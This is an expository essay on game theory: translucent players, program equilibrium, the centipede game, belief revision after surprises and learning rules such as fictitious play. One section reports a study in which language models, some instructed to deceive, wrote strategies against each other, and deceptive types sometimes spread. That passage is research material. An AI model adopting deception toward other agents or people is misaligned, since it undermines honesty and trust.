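Announcing 1 always gives a payoff of 1, and any other number gives at least 1.5, so we remove 1 for both players. Announcing 2 now gives at most 2, while 3 and 4 give at least 2.5, so we remove 2. Then 3 gives at most 3 and 4 gives at least 3.5, so only 4 is left. If the players could choose numbers up to k, this would take k − 1 rounds. After the first round, each removal relies on beliefs about the opponent's reactions. For example, Player 1 can reject 2 because she believes Player 2 would not announce 1 even if he found out she had switched.

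### Does the theory exclude too little?

Ordinary rationalizability also leaves only 4 in this game. Fourny notes that it eliminates every minimax-dominated strategy. Allowing for reactions can therefore make more strategies rational, but never fewer. In the three-by-three game from the second section, both procedures remove right, then bottom, and then stop.

In many familiar games, though, the weaker procedure removes no strategies, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and Ann and Bob's coordination game. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) includes a three-by-three game where only one strategy survives, but also three games with no minimax dominated strategies.

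The safe option in the earlier betting game also survives. A translucent Player 1 can choose it because she thinks that if she bet, Player 2 would see it and make the move that leaves her with nothing. Tossing a coin to choose a bet would still be better on average. But Halpern and Pass consider only domination by pure strategies, and their theorem would fail if they included domination by mixed strategies.

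The theory rules out more outcomes if we also assume that each player knows what the others are doing. Then no player can end up with less than she could guarantee herself using the surviving strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this excludes the two outcomes where only one player cooperates, because the cooperator gets 0 and could guarantee herself 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are still possible.

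So the theory can't predict whether two translucent players will cooperate. This is reasonable if we know nothing about how they would react to each other. But the theorem allows a player to be certain that her opponent will notice any switch and respond in the way that hurts her most, even if she has no evidence for this. To predict more precisely, we need to limit what she may believe about detection.

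Halpern and Pass suggest a limit of this kind, under which a switch may change the probability a player gives to any event concerning the others by at most e. If e is 0, this reduces to rationalizability. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, if Player 1 thinks Player 2 will cooperate with probability b if she cooperates and at least b − e if she defects, she expects 2b from cooperating and at least 1 + 2(b − e) from defecting. Cooperating can therefore be rational only if e is at least 1/2, so a slight fear of detection makes no difference. In the firms' dispute, however, an e of 0.05 can change what the firms do. Halpern and Pass leave the general theory of limited leakage to future work.

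### Cooperation in experiments

Capraro and Halpern (2016) use this idea in *Translucent Players* to explain why people cooperate in experiments even when defecting would earn them more. They consider a player who intends to cooperate and expects each of the others to cooperate with probability β. She thinks that if she defected, each of them would notice with probability α and defect in response.

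In their Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. If she defects, she saves c but reduces the probability that the other player cooperates from β to (1 − α)β, which lowers her expected benefit by αβb. Cooperating is therefore better for her when αβb is greater than c. With b = 2 and c = 1, every payoff is 1 lower than in our usual game. If she is sure that the other player will cooperate (β = 1), α must again be above 1/2 for cooperation to be better.

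They derive similar conditions for three other games and compare them with six patterns that experimenters had already found:

| Game | What cooperating means | When people cooperate more |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Paying a cost to benefit the other player | The benefit is larger or the cost is smaller |
| Traveler's Dilemma: both get the lower of two claims, plus a bonus for the lower claimant and a penalty for the higher | Claiming the maximum | The bonus and penalty are smaller |
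| Public Goods game: each contribution is multiplied and shared among everyone | Contributing everything | Contributions return more, or there are more players |
| Bertrand Competition: the seller with the lowest price gets all the sales | Charging the maximum | There are fewer sellers, or the minimum price is lower |

The theory accounts for why having more players encourages cooperation in the public good game but discourages it in Bertrand Competition. Suppose every dollar contributed to the public good returns 40 cents to each player. A player who keeps her own dollar gains 60 cents but loses 40 cents for each contribution she scares off. With four players, cooperating is rational if αβ is above 0.5. With eleven, αβ needs to be above only 0.15, because she could scare off more contributions. In Bertrand Competition, a seller who charges the maximum sells only if all her competitors do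 too. If she thinks each competitor will do so with probability 0.8, the chance that all of them will is 0.8 with one competitor but only about 0.13 with nine.

Capraro and Halpern assume that people with every combination of α and β are reasonably common, so that they can make predictions about whole populations. To explain why people would fear detection in an anonymous experiment conducted by computer, they suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life, where others can often tell what they are planning. They cite research by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues, who found that people overestimate how well others can read their feelings and detect their lies.

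In another experiment, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found that 90 per cent of people defected in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63 per cent did when they didn't know it. Two theories could explain the difference. A translucent player should defect when she knows the other player's choice, because the other player can no longer react. An evidential reasoner who thinks the players are alike would also defect then, because her own move would no longer be evidence about the other player's. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people expect others to detect their choices or to think as they do.

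The six patterns also have rival explanations. Capraro and Halpern argue that several earlier theories fail to predict some of them. For example, one theory in which players make random mistakes implies that at most half of people will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but nearly 80 per cent did when the benefit was ten times the cost. A theory by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin does predict all six, without requiring that people fear detection. It assumes that people care about everyone's total payoff and about whoever is worst off.

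Capraro and Halpern accept that several factors probably contribute to cooperation. They also make predictions they believe were untested, including that people will cooperate more in the Traveler's Dilemma when the gap between the lowest and highest permitted claims is larger. A more direct test would measure α by asking people how likely they think others are to detect a switch. Capraro and Halpern say such work is still needed.

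### When the reaction is part of the strategy

A player who can read her opponent's instructions doesn't have to guess how he would react. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses a move. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If Player 1 submits any other program, Player 2's program defects, so Player 1 gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

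Player 1 satisfies the independence condition here because she can hold Player 2's program fixed, just as she held his strategy "copy her" fixed when he could see her move. Unlike that strategy, programs don't require either player to move first.

Tennenholtz showed that in two-player games, programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least what that player could guarantee alone. In 2010, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues extended this to outcomes that depend on a shared chance device, using conditional commitments, which are binding plans that depend on one another. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) compares this to the folk theorem for repeated games, where players can support similar outcomes by threatening to punish each other in later rounds; programs do the same in a game played only once.

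Halpern and Pass point out that a program can carry out a punishment that no rational player would choose. In the game of announcing numbers from 1 to 4, suppose both players submit a program that announces 2 if the programs are identical and 1 otherwise. Each gets 2, and a player who submitted a different program would get at most 1.5. But announcing 1 is the worst choice in this game. Under common counterfactual belief of rationality, nobody would expect an opponent to react that way, and only 4 survives. If we assume only ordinary common belief in rationality, a player can expect irrational punishment after a switch, and translucent players who know each other's strategies can support every outcome that Tennenholtz's pure strategies can.

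Tennenholtz's players must also know each other's programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), which formalizes the theory so that a computer can check it, notes that the classical version assumes each program receives the opponent's exact program. Translucent players can cooperate with much less information, or even with none if they wrongly believe that the opponent would detect a switch.

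Comparing programs word for word is fragile, because a program that behaves identically but has one extra space fails the test. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes alternatives. A program can look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate in return, but researchers have made this work only for programs written in a specially designed logic. A program can also simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. One remedy is to have each program sometimes cooperate without running the simulation. In a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, the three best entries ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

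### Language models that read each other's strategies

Language models can read code without needing a proof or an exact match. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time with the programs' descriptive names and comments removed, and 84 per cent with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string. These models could often predict what a strategy would do, at least against one very simple opponent.

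They then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Between stages, the models could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The programs could also read each other's code while playing, as in Tennenholtz's theory. They did this most in the first stage and much less afterwards. But the models kept responding to their opponents, as a judge model classed only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one.

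The models therefore reacted mostly by rewriting their programs between stages, rather than through the programs themselves. A player who held the opponent's current program fixed would be able to predict how it will respond to her moves in this stage, but not how the model will rewrite it for the next one. Opponents that adapt over repeated play raise separate questions about learning.

Reading each other's code didn't always protect cooperation either. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instructed some models to cooperate, others to deceive, and others to maximize their payoff. They used the results to calculate which types would spread in a population where successful types become more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the payoff maximizers always took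 over.

Glass replaces the programs with strategies written in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, reads the other player's strategy and then either splits a sum of money or keeps it all. A language model makes this decision by applying the dictator's strategy. Each of nine strategies played against all nine, including itself, in both roles. The strategy that shared with exactly those that would share with it scored highest, and the one that always kept the money scored lowest.

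A player who switched from the best strategy to the worst would stop sharing with eight recipients, but only one dictator would share with her instead of eight. Under Glass's payoffs, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as she loses by giving one, so the switch would lose her far more than it saved. She can work this out while holding the other eight strategies fixed, because each already specifies the response to hers.

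The results depend on which nine strategies Glass included and how the language model interprets them. For example, if two players would each share only with someone who would share with them, either both sharing or both keeping everything is consistent with their strategies. The model chose sharing. In both studies, the document or program that the opponent reads also determines what the player does. An opponent can rely much less on a published strategy if the player can ignore it.

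### Interventions before and after the others choose

Causal games represent a game as a network of variables that influence one another, some of which represent the players' decisions. An intervention sets one of these variables from outside, for example by forcing a player to make a certain move. Its effect depends on whether it happens before or after the other players choose their strategies (called "policies" in this literature and in machine learning).

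Suppose Ann and Bob are about to play u and l, which would give them 3 each, and someone forces Ann to play d. If this happens after Bob has chosen his policy and he can't see her move, he still plays l and both get nothing. If he learns of it before choosing his policy, he plays r and both get 1. If he can see Ann's move, an intervention after the policies are chosen can still change his move. For example, if his policy is to play l when he sees u and r when he sees d, he will play r without changing his policy.

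The standard test of rationality treats a player's switch as an intervention made after the others have chosen their policies. If the player is translucent, the others may learn of the switch while they can still change their policies. Suppose Ann thinks Bob would learn of a switch to d with probability e and would then play r. She expects e × 1 + (1 − e) × 0 = e from switching. She gets 3 from u, so she stays with u however likely detection is.

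To predict the effect of an earlier intervention, we also need to know how the others would choose their new policies, as in the preliminary game that Maiti and colleagues describe. The game may then have more than one equilibrium. If someone raised Ann and Bob's payoffs from (d, r) to 2 each before they chose, (u, l) and (d, r) would both still be equilibria, so we couldn't tell from the change alone which they would play.

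It also matters whether the player who is forced to act can still react. Suppose someone forces Player 1 to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and tells Player 2 about this before he chooses. If Player 2 had planned to cooperate only because he feared that Player 1 would detect a switch and defect, he no longer has a reason to cooperate, so he defects.

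## What does a fixed strategy say about situations that are never reached?

When players take turns, one player can end the game before the other has moved. Whether that was a wise choice may still depend on what the other player would have done. The standard example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal devised in the early 1980s. Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998) analyses a family of these games. In the three-move version, Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again. At each move, the player can go out, which ends the game, or stay in.

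| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes out at once | 2 | 1 |
| Ann stays in, Bob goes out | 1 | 4 |
| Both stay in, then Ann goes out | 4 | 3 |
| Both stay in, then Ann stays in again | 3 | 6 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At her second move, Ann would get 4 by going out and 3 by staying in, so she would go out. Bob would therefore get 3 by staying in and 4 by going out, so he would go out. At her first move, Ann would then get 1 by staying in and 2 by going out, so she goes out at once. These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, Reinhard Selten's term for strategies that are a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.

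Ann's strategy is "out, then out", although she never carries out the second instruction. Bob never carries out his instruction either, but it is the only reason Ann goes out.

Bonanno (2021), in *Rational play in games*, asks what it means to say that a player "plays" such an instruction. It could describe a plan that Bob made before the game, what he would do in the closest state where he gets to move, or only what Ann believes about him. These can differ, since Bob may plan to go out and then reconsider when Ann surprises him. Bonanno quotes Joseph Halpern, who suspects that the notion of a strategy is a source of the confusion about backward induction.

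### Beliefs after a surprise

Suppose Bob is certain at the start that Ann will go out at once. If she stays in, he has to choose without help from his conjecture, because updating it would again require dividing by zero. Battigalli and Bonanno describe a principle of belief persistence, under which people who learn something new should keep as many of their old beliefs as they can. If the news fits some of the states Bob considered possible, he keeps only those. If it rules out all of them, the principle doesn't determine which states he should consider instead.

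Bob needs a belief about Ann's second move. If he thinks she will stay in again with probability q, staying in is worth 3(1 − q) + 6q = 3 + 3q to him, and he prefers it to going out when q is above 1/3. So Ann's best first move depends on a belief that Bob would form only in a situation he considers impossible.

Theorists therefore give each player a conditional probability system, an idea that comes from the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. It contains a separate conjecture for every situation the player might find himself in. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, write μ(A | B) for the probability of A given B, where B contains everything about the opponents that fits the moves so far. The system must meet three conditions:

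- μ(B | B) = 1, so the player believes what he has observed.
- For each B, the numbers μ(A | B) form an ordinary probability distribution.
- If A is part of B and B is part of C, then μ(A | C) = μ(A | B) × μ(B | C).

The third condition is the usual rule for conditional probabilities, written without a division. When B had a positive probability, it settles what the player must believe after learning B. When B had probability zero, both sides are zero and the condition allows any μ(A | B). Here are two systems that Bob could have:

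| | Ann goes out at once | Ann stays in, then goes out | Ann stays in twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems, at the start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First system, after Ann stays in | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second system, after Ann stays in | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the first system Bob's best plan is to go out, and with the second it is to stay in. Either way, he can choose his plan before the game and keep to it. If Ann stays in, his beliefs change but his strategy doesn't, so she can hold his strategy fixed when she compares going out with staying in, just as in a one-shot game. She needs to consider how his beliefs would change only to work out which strategy he has.

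Battigalli and Siniscalchi call a player rational if her strategy is a best response at every point the strategy allows play to reach, given the conjecture she would have there. This definition doesn't restrict what she would do at points her strategy rules out. If Ann goes out at once because she expects Bob to go out, "out, then stay in" still counts as rational, although staying in at the second move would be a mistake.

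Some games combine turns with simultaneous moves. In one version of the game where a couple chooses between the ballet and the football, Player 1 first decides whether to spend the evening with Player 2 or alone. If she joins him, they choose separately where to go. By joining him she tells him something about her plans, so his beliefs may change. But he hasn't done anything yet, so she learns nothing about his plans. If, before joining him, she thought he would go to the ballet with probability 0.7, she must still think so afterwards and use 0.7 to evaluate both the ballet and the football.

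This is own-action independence, which means that a player's beliefs about the others' simultaneous moves do not depend on her own move. It extends the independence condition to games with several stages. Battigalli and Siniscalchi build it into their framework by letting players condition their beliefs only on facts about their opponents. A player in this framework can't treat her own choice as evidence about another player's, as the twins do.

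A conditional probability system allows a wider range of beliefs when a player has several opponents. In one of Bonanno's games, Player 3 expects both other players to make a certain move and has a turn only if at least one of them does something else. Under sequential equilibrium, a standard refinement of Nash equilibrium, Player 3 must then assign probability zero to both having deviated. Player 3's best move depends on this probability, and Bonanno sees no compelling reason for it to be zero. Aumann allowed a third party to think that a hidden common cause links two people's choices, and Player 3 could likewise suspect that something unseen led both players to deviate.

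### Does common knowledge of rationality lead to backward induction?

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, Aumann (1995) proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. He assumed that no payoffs are tied, but *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) notes that it is enough to exclude ties that matter to a player's choice.

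Aumann's theorem uses a demanding notion that he calls substantive rationality, under which every player would choose rationally at each of her decision points, including those she knows play will not reach. Material rationality requires rational choices only at the points that play reaches.

Many people have objected that the argument undermines itself. Ann goes out because of what Bob would do if she stayed in. But if she stayed in, it would no longer be common knowledge that both are rational, so Bob may have no reason to expect her to be rational at her second move. Pacuit and Roy raise this problem with a similar game. If Bob has to move, either Ann has made a mistake or she doubts his rationality or what he expects of her. Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily keep following backward induction after someone had departed from it, and later wrote that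 he thought this was generally accepted.

Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* recounts a discussion at a 1998 conference where Aumann stated his theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction. Stalnaker then stated his own theorem that it does not. Halpern showed that both theorems are correct under suitable assumptions, because Aumann and Stalnaker mean different things by "if play reached this point".

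The difference shows up in a game where backward induction would serve both players well:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 2 | 2 |
| Ann passes, Bob stops | 1 | 1 |
| Both pass, then Ann chooses high | 3 | 3 |
| Both pass, then Ann chooses low | 0 | 0 |

By backward induction, Ann would choose high at her second move, so Bob would pass. Ann therefore passes at her first move, and both get 3. Suppose instead that Ann's strategy is to stop at once but to choose high if her second move were reached, that Bob's strategy is to stop, and that all of this is common knowledge. Is Bob's strategy rational at a point he knows play will not reach?

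On Aumann's reading, it isn't rational for Bob to stop. Bob knows that Ann would choose high, and if he keeps this belief when she passes, he gets 3 by passing and only 1 by stopping. A substantively rational Bob would therefore pass, and Ann, knowing this, would pass too.

Stalnaker's reading depends on what Bob would believe if Ann passed. She knows that he would stop, so she would get 1 less by passing. Bob could conclude that she is careless and would choose low at her next move, in which case stopping is his best move. Ann is then right to stop at once. If she did reach her second move, she would choose high, so she is rational there as well. Both players are substantively rational, this is common knowledge, and they get 2 each.

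On both readings, Ann can hold Bob's strategy fixed while she compares stopping with passing. The readings differ on whether her surprising move may change Bob's belief about what she would do later. Halpern captures Aumann's reading with a condition on closest states. In the closest state where play reaches a given point, players may not consider possible any continuation from there that they had already ruled out, though they may rule out more. Stalnaker's version violates this condition because Bob begins to think that Ann might choose low.

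It is hard to see why a rational Bob would have to meet this condition. Ann makes both moves, and someone who has just made one mistake may well make another. Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, holds that whether a choice is rational depends on the player's policy for revising her beliefs as well as on her current beliefs. In an earlier paper, *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, he pointed out that some models leave no room for such a policy because they treat every certainty as correct. Like Cartesian sceptics, players in these models are certain only of necessary truths and the contents of their own minds, so they couldn't be certain that another player is rational unless that were a necessary truth.

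Aumann considers the objection about self-undermining arguments unsound, but he also shows that the centipede can be analysed without answering it. He assumes common knowledge only of material rationality and works forwards. Across all the states compatible with this assumption, there is a latest move that anyone makes. If it were Ann's second move, Bob would know when he moved that play would go no further than that, so staying in would earn him 3 and going out would earn him 4. He would go out, and Ann would never make a second move. If the latest move were Bob's, Ann would know that he would go out, and she would do better to go out first. So the latest move is Ann's first, and she ends the game.

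This proof doesn't depend on what anyone would do at a point that play doesn't reach. But it doesn't work for every game. In the game with the high and low payoffs, Ann can stop at once and still be materially rational, because she knows that Bob would stop. Bob never moves, so any plan he has is consistent with material rationality.

The proof also depends on knowledge, which can't be false. If the players only have common belief in rationality at the start, Ann can rationally stay in. Suppose Bob is certain that she will go out at once, because he thinks she expects him to go out. If she stayed in, he would decide that she was careless and expect her to stay in again, so he plans to stay in if she does. Ann is certain that this is his plan, so she stays in. He stays in too, and she then goes out and gets 4, leaving him with 3. Both are rational, and before the game they commonly believe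 that they are. Bob is wrong only about what Ann expects of him and therefore about what she will do. *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information* (Clausing, 2004) concludes more generally that true common belief in rationality before the game does not guarantee backward induction. The players also need suitable beliefs at later points, which Clausing calls "forward belief".

### Explaining a surprising move

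Instead of believing that Ann was careless, Bob could have believed that she stayed in because she expected him to stay in, which would have been rational (and was in fact her reason). Battigalli and Siniscalchi require players to look for explanations like this. A player strongly believes a proposition if he is certain of it at the start and remains certain as long as the moves he sees are compatible with it. They compare strong belief to a "working hypothesis". If Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational, he still believes it when she stays in. He then expects her to go out at her second move, so he goes out himself. If Ann knows this about him, she goes out at once.

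Under Andrés Perea's alternative, belief in future rationality, a player believes at every point in the game that the others will choose rationally from then on, whatever they have done so far. The player doesn't have to find a reason for their earlier moves. In the centipede game, this also leads Bob to expect that Ann will go out at her second move.

The two assumptions can disagree, as Bonanno shows with a game from Perea. Player 1 can stop, in which case she gets 3 and Player 2 gets nothing. If she continues, they choose simultaneously (with the strategies renamed):

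| | Player 2: left | Player 2: centre | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: bottom | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

Suppose that Player 1 unexpectedly continues. With common belief in future rationality, Player 2 thinks only about the table. Right always gives him 0, so a rational Player 1 won't expect him to play it. If he doesn't play right, top gives her 2 and bottom gives her 1, so he expects top, and his best response is left.

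With strong belief in rationality, he looks for a rational explanation of why she gave up a certain 3. She can't be planning to play top, which would give her at most 2, so she must be hoping for the 4 she gets if she plays bottom and he plays right. Playing right would be irrational for him, but if she expects him to do it, her own choice is rational. He therefore expects bottom and plays centre.

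Player 1 can follow either line of reasoning, and both lead her to expect at most 2 from continuing, so she stops. The two assumptions predict the same behaviour and differ only in Player 2's plan. Watching rational players would not show which assumption is right, but an experimenter could find out by forcing Player 1 to continue.

The same disagreement can arise when the players move one at a time. In a game from Philip Reny, Players 1 and 2 alternate and either can stop:

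| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at her first move | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at his first move | 1 | 2 |
| Player 1 stops at her second move | 2 | 1 |
| Player 2 stops at his second move | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 0 |

By backward induction, Player 2 should stop at his first move, because Player 1 would stop at her next one and leave him with 1. But if Player 1 had planned to stop at her second move, she could have got at most 2, so she would have done better to take the 3 at the start. If Player 2 strongly believes that Player 1 is rational, he therefore concludes that she is aiming for the 4. He continues and plans to stop at his second move, which would give him 3. Player 1 still stops at her first move. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that in any game of perfect information where no player is indifferent between two endings, repeated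 strong belief in rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome, but not always to backward-induction plans at points that are never reached.

With simultaneous moves, the two assumptions can also imply different outcomes. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use a version of the couple's game in which Player 1 can first opt out. Suppose an evening alone is worth 1.5 to her, while going out with Player 2 is worth 2 at the ballet and 1 at the football. If she joins him, strong belief leads him to think that she is going to the ballet, since she would not have given up 1.5 for at most 1. He therefore goes to the ballet, and she does best to join him. Belief in future rationality also allows another outcome, because once she has joined him, either choice could be rational for her. He may then expect her to choose the football and go there too. If she foresees this, she spends the evening alone.

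A player can be certain of two things at the start of a game and still be unable to strongly believe both. Player 2 might be certain at first that Player 1 is rational and that she expects him to go to the football. Together these imply that she will stay away. Each is compatible with her joining him, but the combination isn't, so if she appears, he has to give up at least one. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use a principle of Battigalli's, under which players credit their opponents with the highest degree of strategic sophistication that fits their moves. In a four-move centipede, Player 2 first assumes that Player 1 is sophisticated enough to stop at once. If she doesn't, he assumes that she has the next degree down and will stop at her second move.

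The model also has to include a type of Player 1 who rationally joins Player 2. Otherwise, strong belief doesn't restrict what he believes when she joins him, and he may think her irrational and go to the football. To avoid this, Battigalli and Siniscalchi use models that contain every possible system of conditional beliefs. They don't claim that theirs is the correct way to respond to surprises, and they acknowledge that the assumptions are strong.

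Player 2 could also question what Player 1 wants. In Perea's (2004) *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, players keep believing that each opponent is following an optimal strategy, and change their beliefs about the opponent's preferences as little as possible. In the three-move centipede, Bob could suppose that Ann would rather have him end the game than end it herself. This would explain why she stayed in, and it would give him no reason to doubt that she prefers 4 to 3 at her second move, so he would still go out.

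Strong belief is a sensible response to a surprising move if people move deliberately, because it uses their past moves as evidence about their plans. Belief in future rationality fits better if the surprising move is more likely to be unintended, since it is then little evidence of what the player will do next.

### Mistakes that the players never discover

So far Player 1 has been able to work out Player 2's plan from his payoffs and beliefs. Suppose she can't, and has to choose between a safe payoff of 1 and entering a market where Player 2 is already in business. If she enters, he can share the market, which gives them 2 each, or start a price war, which gives them both 0. He would share, but she is certain he would start a price war, so she expects 0 from entering and takes the safe 1.

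Given her conjecture, her choice is rational. She expects to get 1 and does, so her conjecture is correct about everything that happens, and she has no reason to change her mind if they play again. A record of their past games wouldn't help because, like training data, it can't show the results of actions that nobody took. She therefore gets 1 less than she could have every time, without ever finding out.

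She doesn't have to be certain that he wouldn't share. If she thinks he would share with probability p, entering is worth 2p to her, so she may stay out whenever p is 1/2 or less. But if she knows his payoffs and believes he would choose rationally after she enters, she will expect him to share and won't stay out.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named such situations self-confirming equilibria in 1993. In Bonanno's definition, each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs about the others' strategies, and these beliefs are correct along the path that play actually takes but may be wrong off it. "Stay out" and "share" are therefore a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because Player 1 would gain by entering against Player 2's actual strategy.

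An observer who saw only that Player 1 stayed out could still explain it with a Nash equilibrium. If Player 2 really would start a price war, staying out would be her best response, and he would lose nothing by having this plan because he never has to carry it out. (The plan is not subgame perfect, since a price war would be irrational if she did enter.) With three players, even this explanation can fail. In an example that Bonanno takes from Fudenberg and Levine, Player 1 can hand the move to Player 3 or let Player 2 decide. Player 2 can then hand the move to Player 3 or end the game. If neither hands it over, the three players get 1, 1 and 2. Otherwise Player 3 goes left or right without knowing who handed over the move:

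| | Player 3: left | Player 3: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 handed over the move | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 1 |
| Player 2 handed over the move | 0, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose Player 1 is certain that Player 3 would go left, while Player 2 is certain that Player 3 would go right. Each expects to get 0 by letting Player 3 move, so neither does. Each gets 1, as expected, and neither learns that they disagree about Player 3.

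No Nash equilibrium has this outcome. Let λ be the probability that Player 3 would go left. Player 1 would get 3(1 − λ) on average by handing over the move, so she is willing to refrain only if λ is at least 2/3. Player 2 would get 3λ on average by doing the same, so he is willing to refrain only if λ is at most 1/3. No value of λ meets both conditions. Players 1 and 2 each satisfy the independence condition and hold Player 3's strategy fixed, but they hold different strategies fixed. Player 3 has no interest in correcting either of them, since Player 3's best possible payoff is 2, which comes from never having to move.

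Bonanno doubts that we need to settle what Player 3 would do. Either move could be rational, depending on who Player 3 thinks handed over the move, and the theory of closest states gives us no way to choose between them. He proposes models without strategies, in which a state specifies only the moves players actually make and their beliefs when they make them. Such a model can explain why Players 1 and 2 act as they do. But it doesn't determine whether Player 1 would have done better to hand over the move, since she would have gained 2 if Player 3 had gone right and lost 1 if Player 3 had gone left.

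## Do learning algorithms hold the opponent's strategy fixed?

The player who stayed out of the market never saw how her opponent would treat an entrant, so she had nothing to learn from. Players who watch each other move in game after game can revise their conjectures. The right way to revise them depends on how the players think the opponent behaves over time, and the oldest learning rule assumes that his behaviour never changes.

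### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player keeps a tally of the opponent's past moves. She takes the proportions as her conjecture about his next move and plays a best response. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) writes the update so that she can start with an opinion, as if she had already watched him for w rounds. If yₖ lists the probabilities she gives to his moves after k rounds, then

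yₖ = [(w + k − 1) yₖ₋₁ + e] / (w + k),

where e has a 1 for the move he has just made and a 0 for every other move. An observation from long ago counts as much as a recent one. That makes sense if he chooses every move with the same unknown probabilities, which is the stationarity assumption for a single round.

Suppose Rowena and Colin both learn this way. She wins if their choices match and he wins if they don't. Both start with heads and no prior opinion, and a player who is indifferent repeats the last move:

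| Round | Rowena | Colin | Winner | Colin's heads and tails so far | Rowena's heads and tails so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | Rowena | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | heads | tails | Colin | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| 3 | heads | tails | Colin | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |
| 4 | tails | tails | Rowena | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |
| 5 | tails | tails | Rowena | 1, 4 | 3, 2 |
| 6 | tails | tails | Rowena | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |
| 7 | tails | tails | Rowena | 1, 6 | 3, 4 |
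| 8 | tails | heads | Colin | 2, 6 | 3, 5 |

Rowena keeps playing tails until round 13. She loses six rounds in a row, because it takes that long for Colin's recent heads to outnumber his old tails. She then plays heads for eighteen rounds.

Within each round, Rowena uses the same conjecture to evaluate heads and tails, so she satisfies the independence condition. But her stationarity assumption is false, because Colin reacts to her moves. If she knew that he used fictitious play, she could predict each of his moves from a tally of her own past moves.

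Even so, each player's proportion of heads approaches one half, as in the equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average behaviour converges to equilibrium in every two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss.

Fictitious play may take a very long time to converge. Theorists measure its progress by the total amount the two players could gain by switching to best responses against each other's average play. Samuel Karlin conjectured that after t rounds this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, so four times as many rounds would be enough to halve it. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game where halving it takes eight times as many. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs games where the gap shrinks only as fast as 1/t^(1/k), for any whole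 number k of 2 or more. With k = 10, each player has 116 moves and halving the gap takes 1,024 times as many rounds.

In other kinds of game the averages may never settle, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they choose the same item. One remedy is to drop part of the stationarity assumption. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) mentions a variant called anticipatory fictitious play, in which each player works out what the opponent would do next under ordinary fictitious play and also takes that move into account.

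### Learning from rewards alone

Fictitious play requires a player to see her opponent's moves. In many forms of reinforcement learning, the learner sees only her own actions and rewards. She keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action a is worth, and after taking the action and receiving a reward r, she changes the estimate to

(1 − α) Q(a) + α r,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast she learns. She mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. In independent reinforcement learning, every player does this separately and treats the others as part of the environment, like the weather.

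The standard theory assumes that this environment is stationary. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) say in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this assumption is invalid when the other players are also learning, and that it leads to poor results in practice, especially in social dilemmas.

Suppose Player 1 cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma for a hundred rounds while Player 2 also cooperates, so she estimates that cooperating is worth 2. Player 2 then learns to defect at about the time she tries defecting, so she estimates that defecting is worth 1. Defecting would have earned her 1 more in every round, but she concludes that cooperating is better because she evaluated the two moves against different strategies. She has accidentally violated the independence condition, even though she doesn't believe that her move affects his.

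### Learning about a strategy for the whole series

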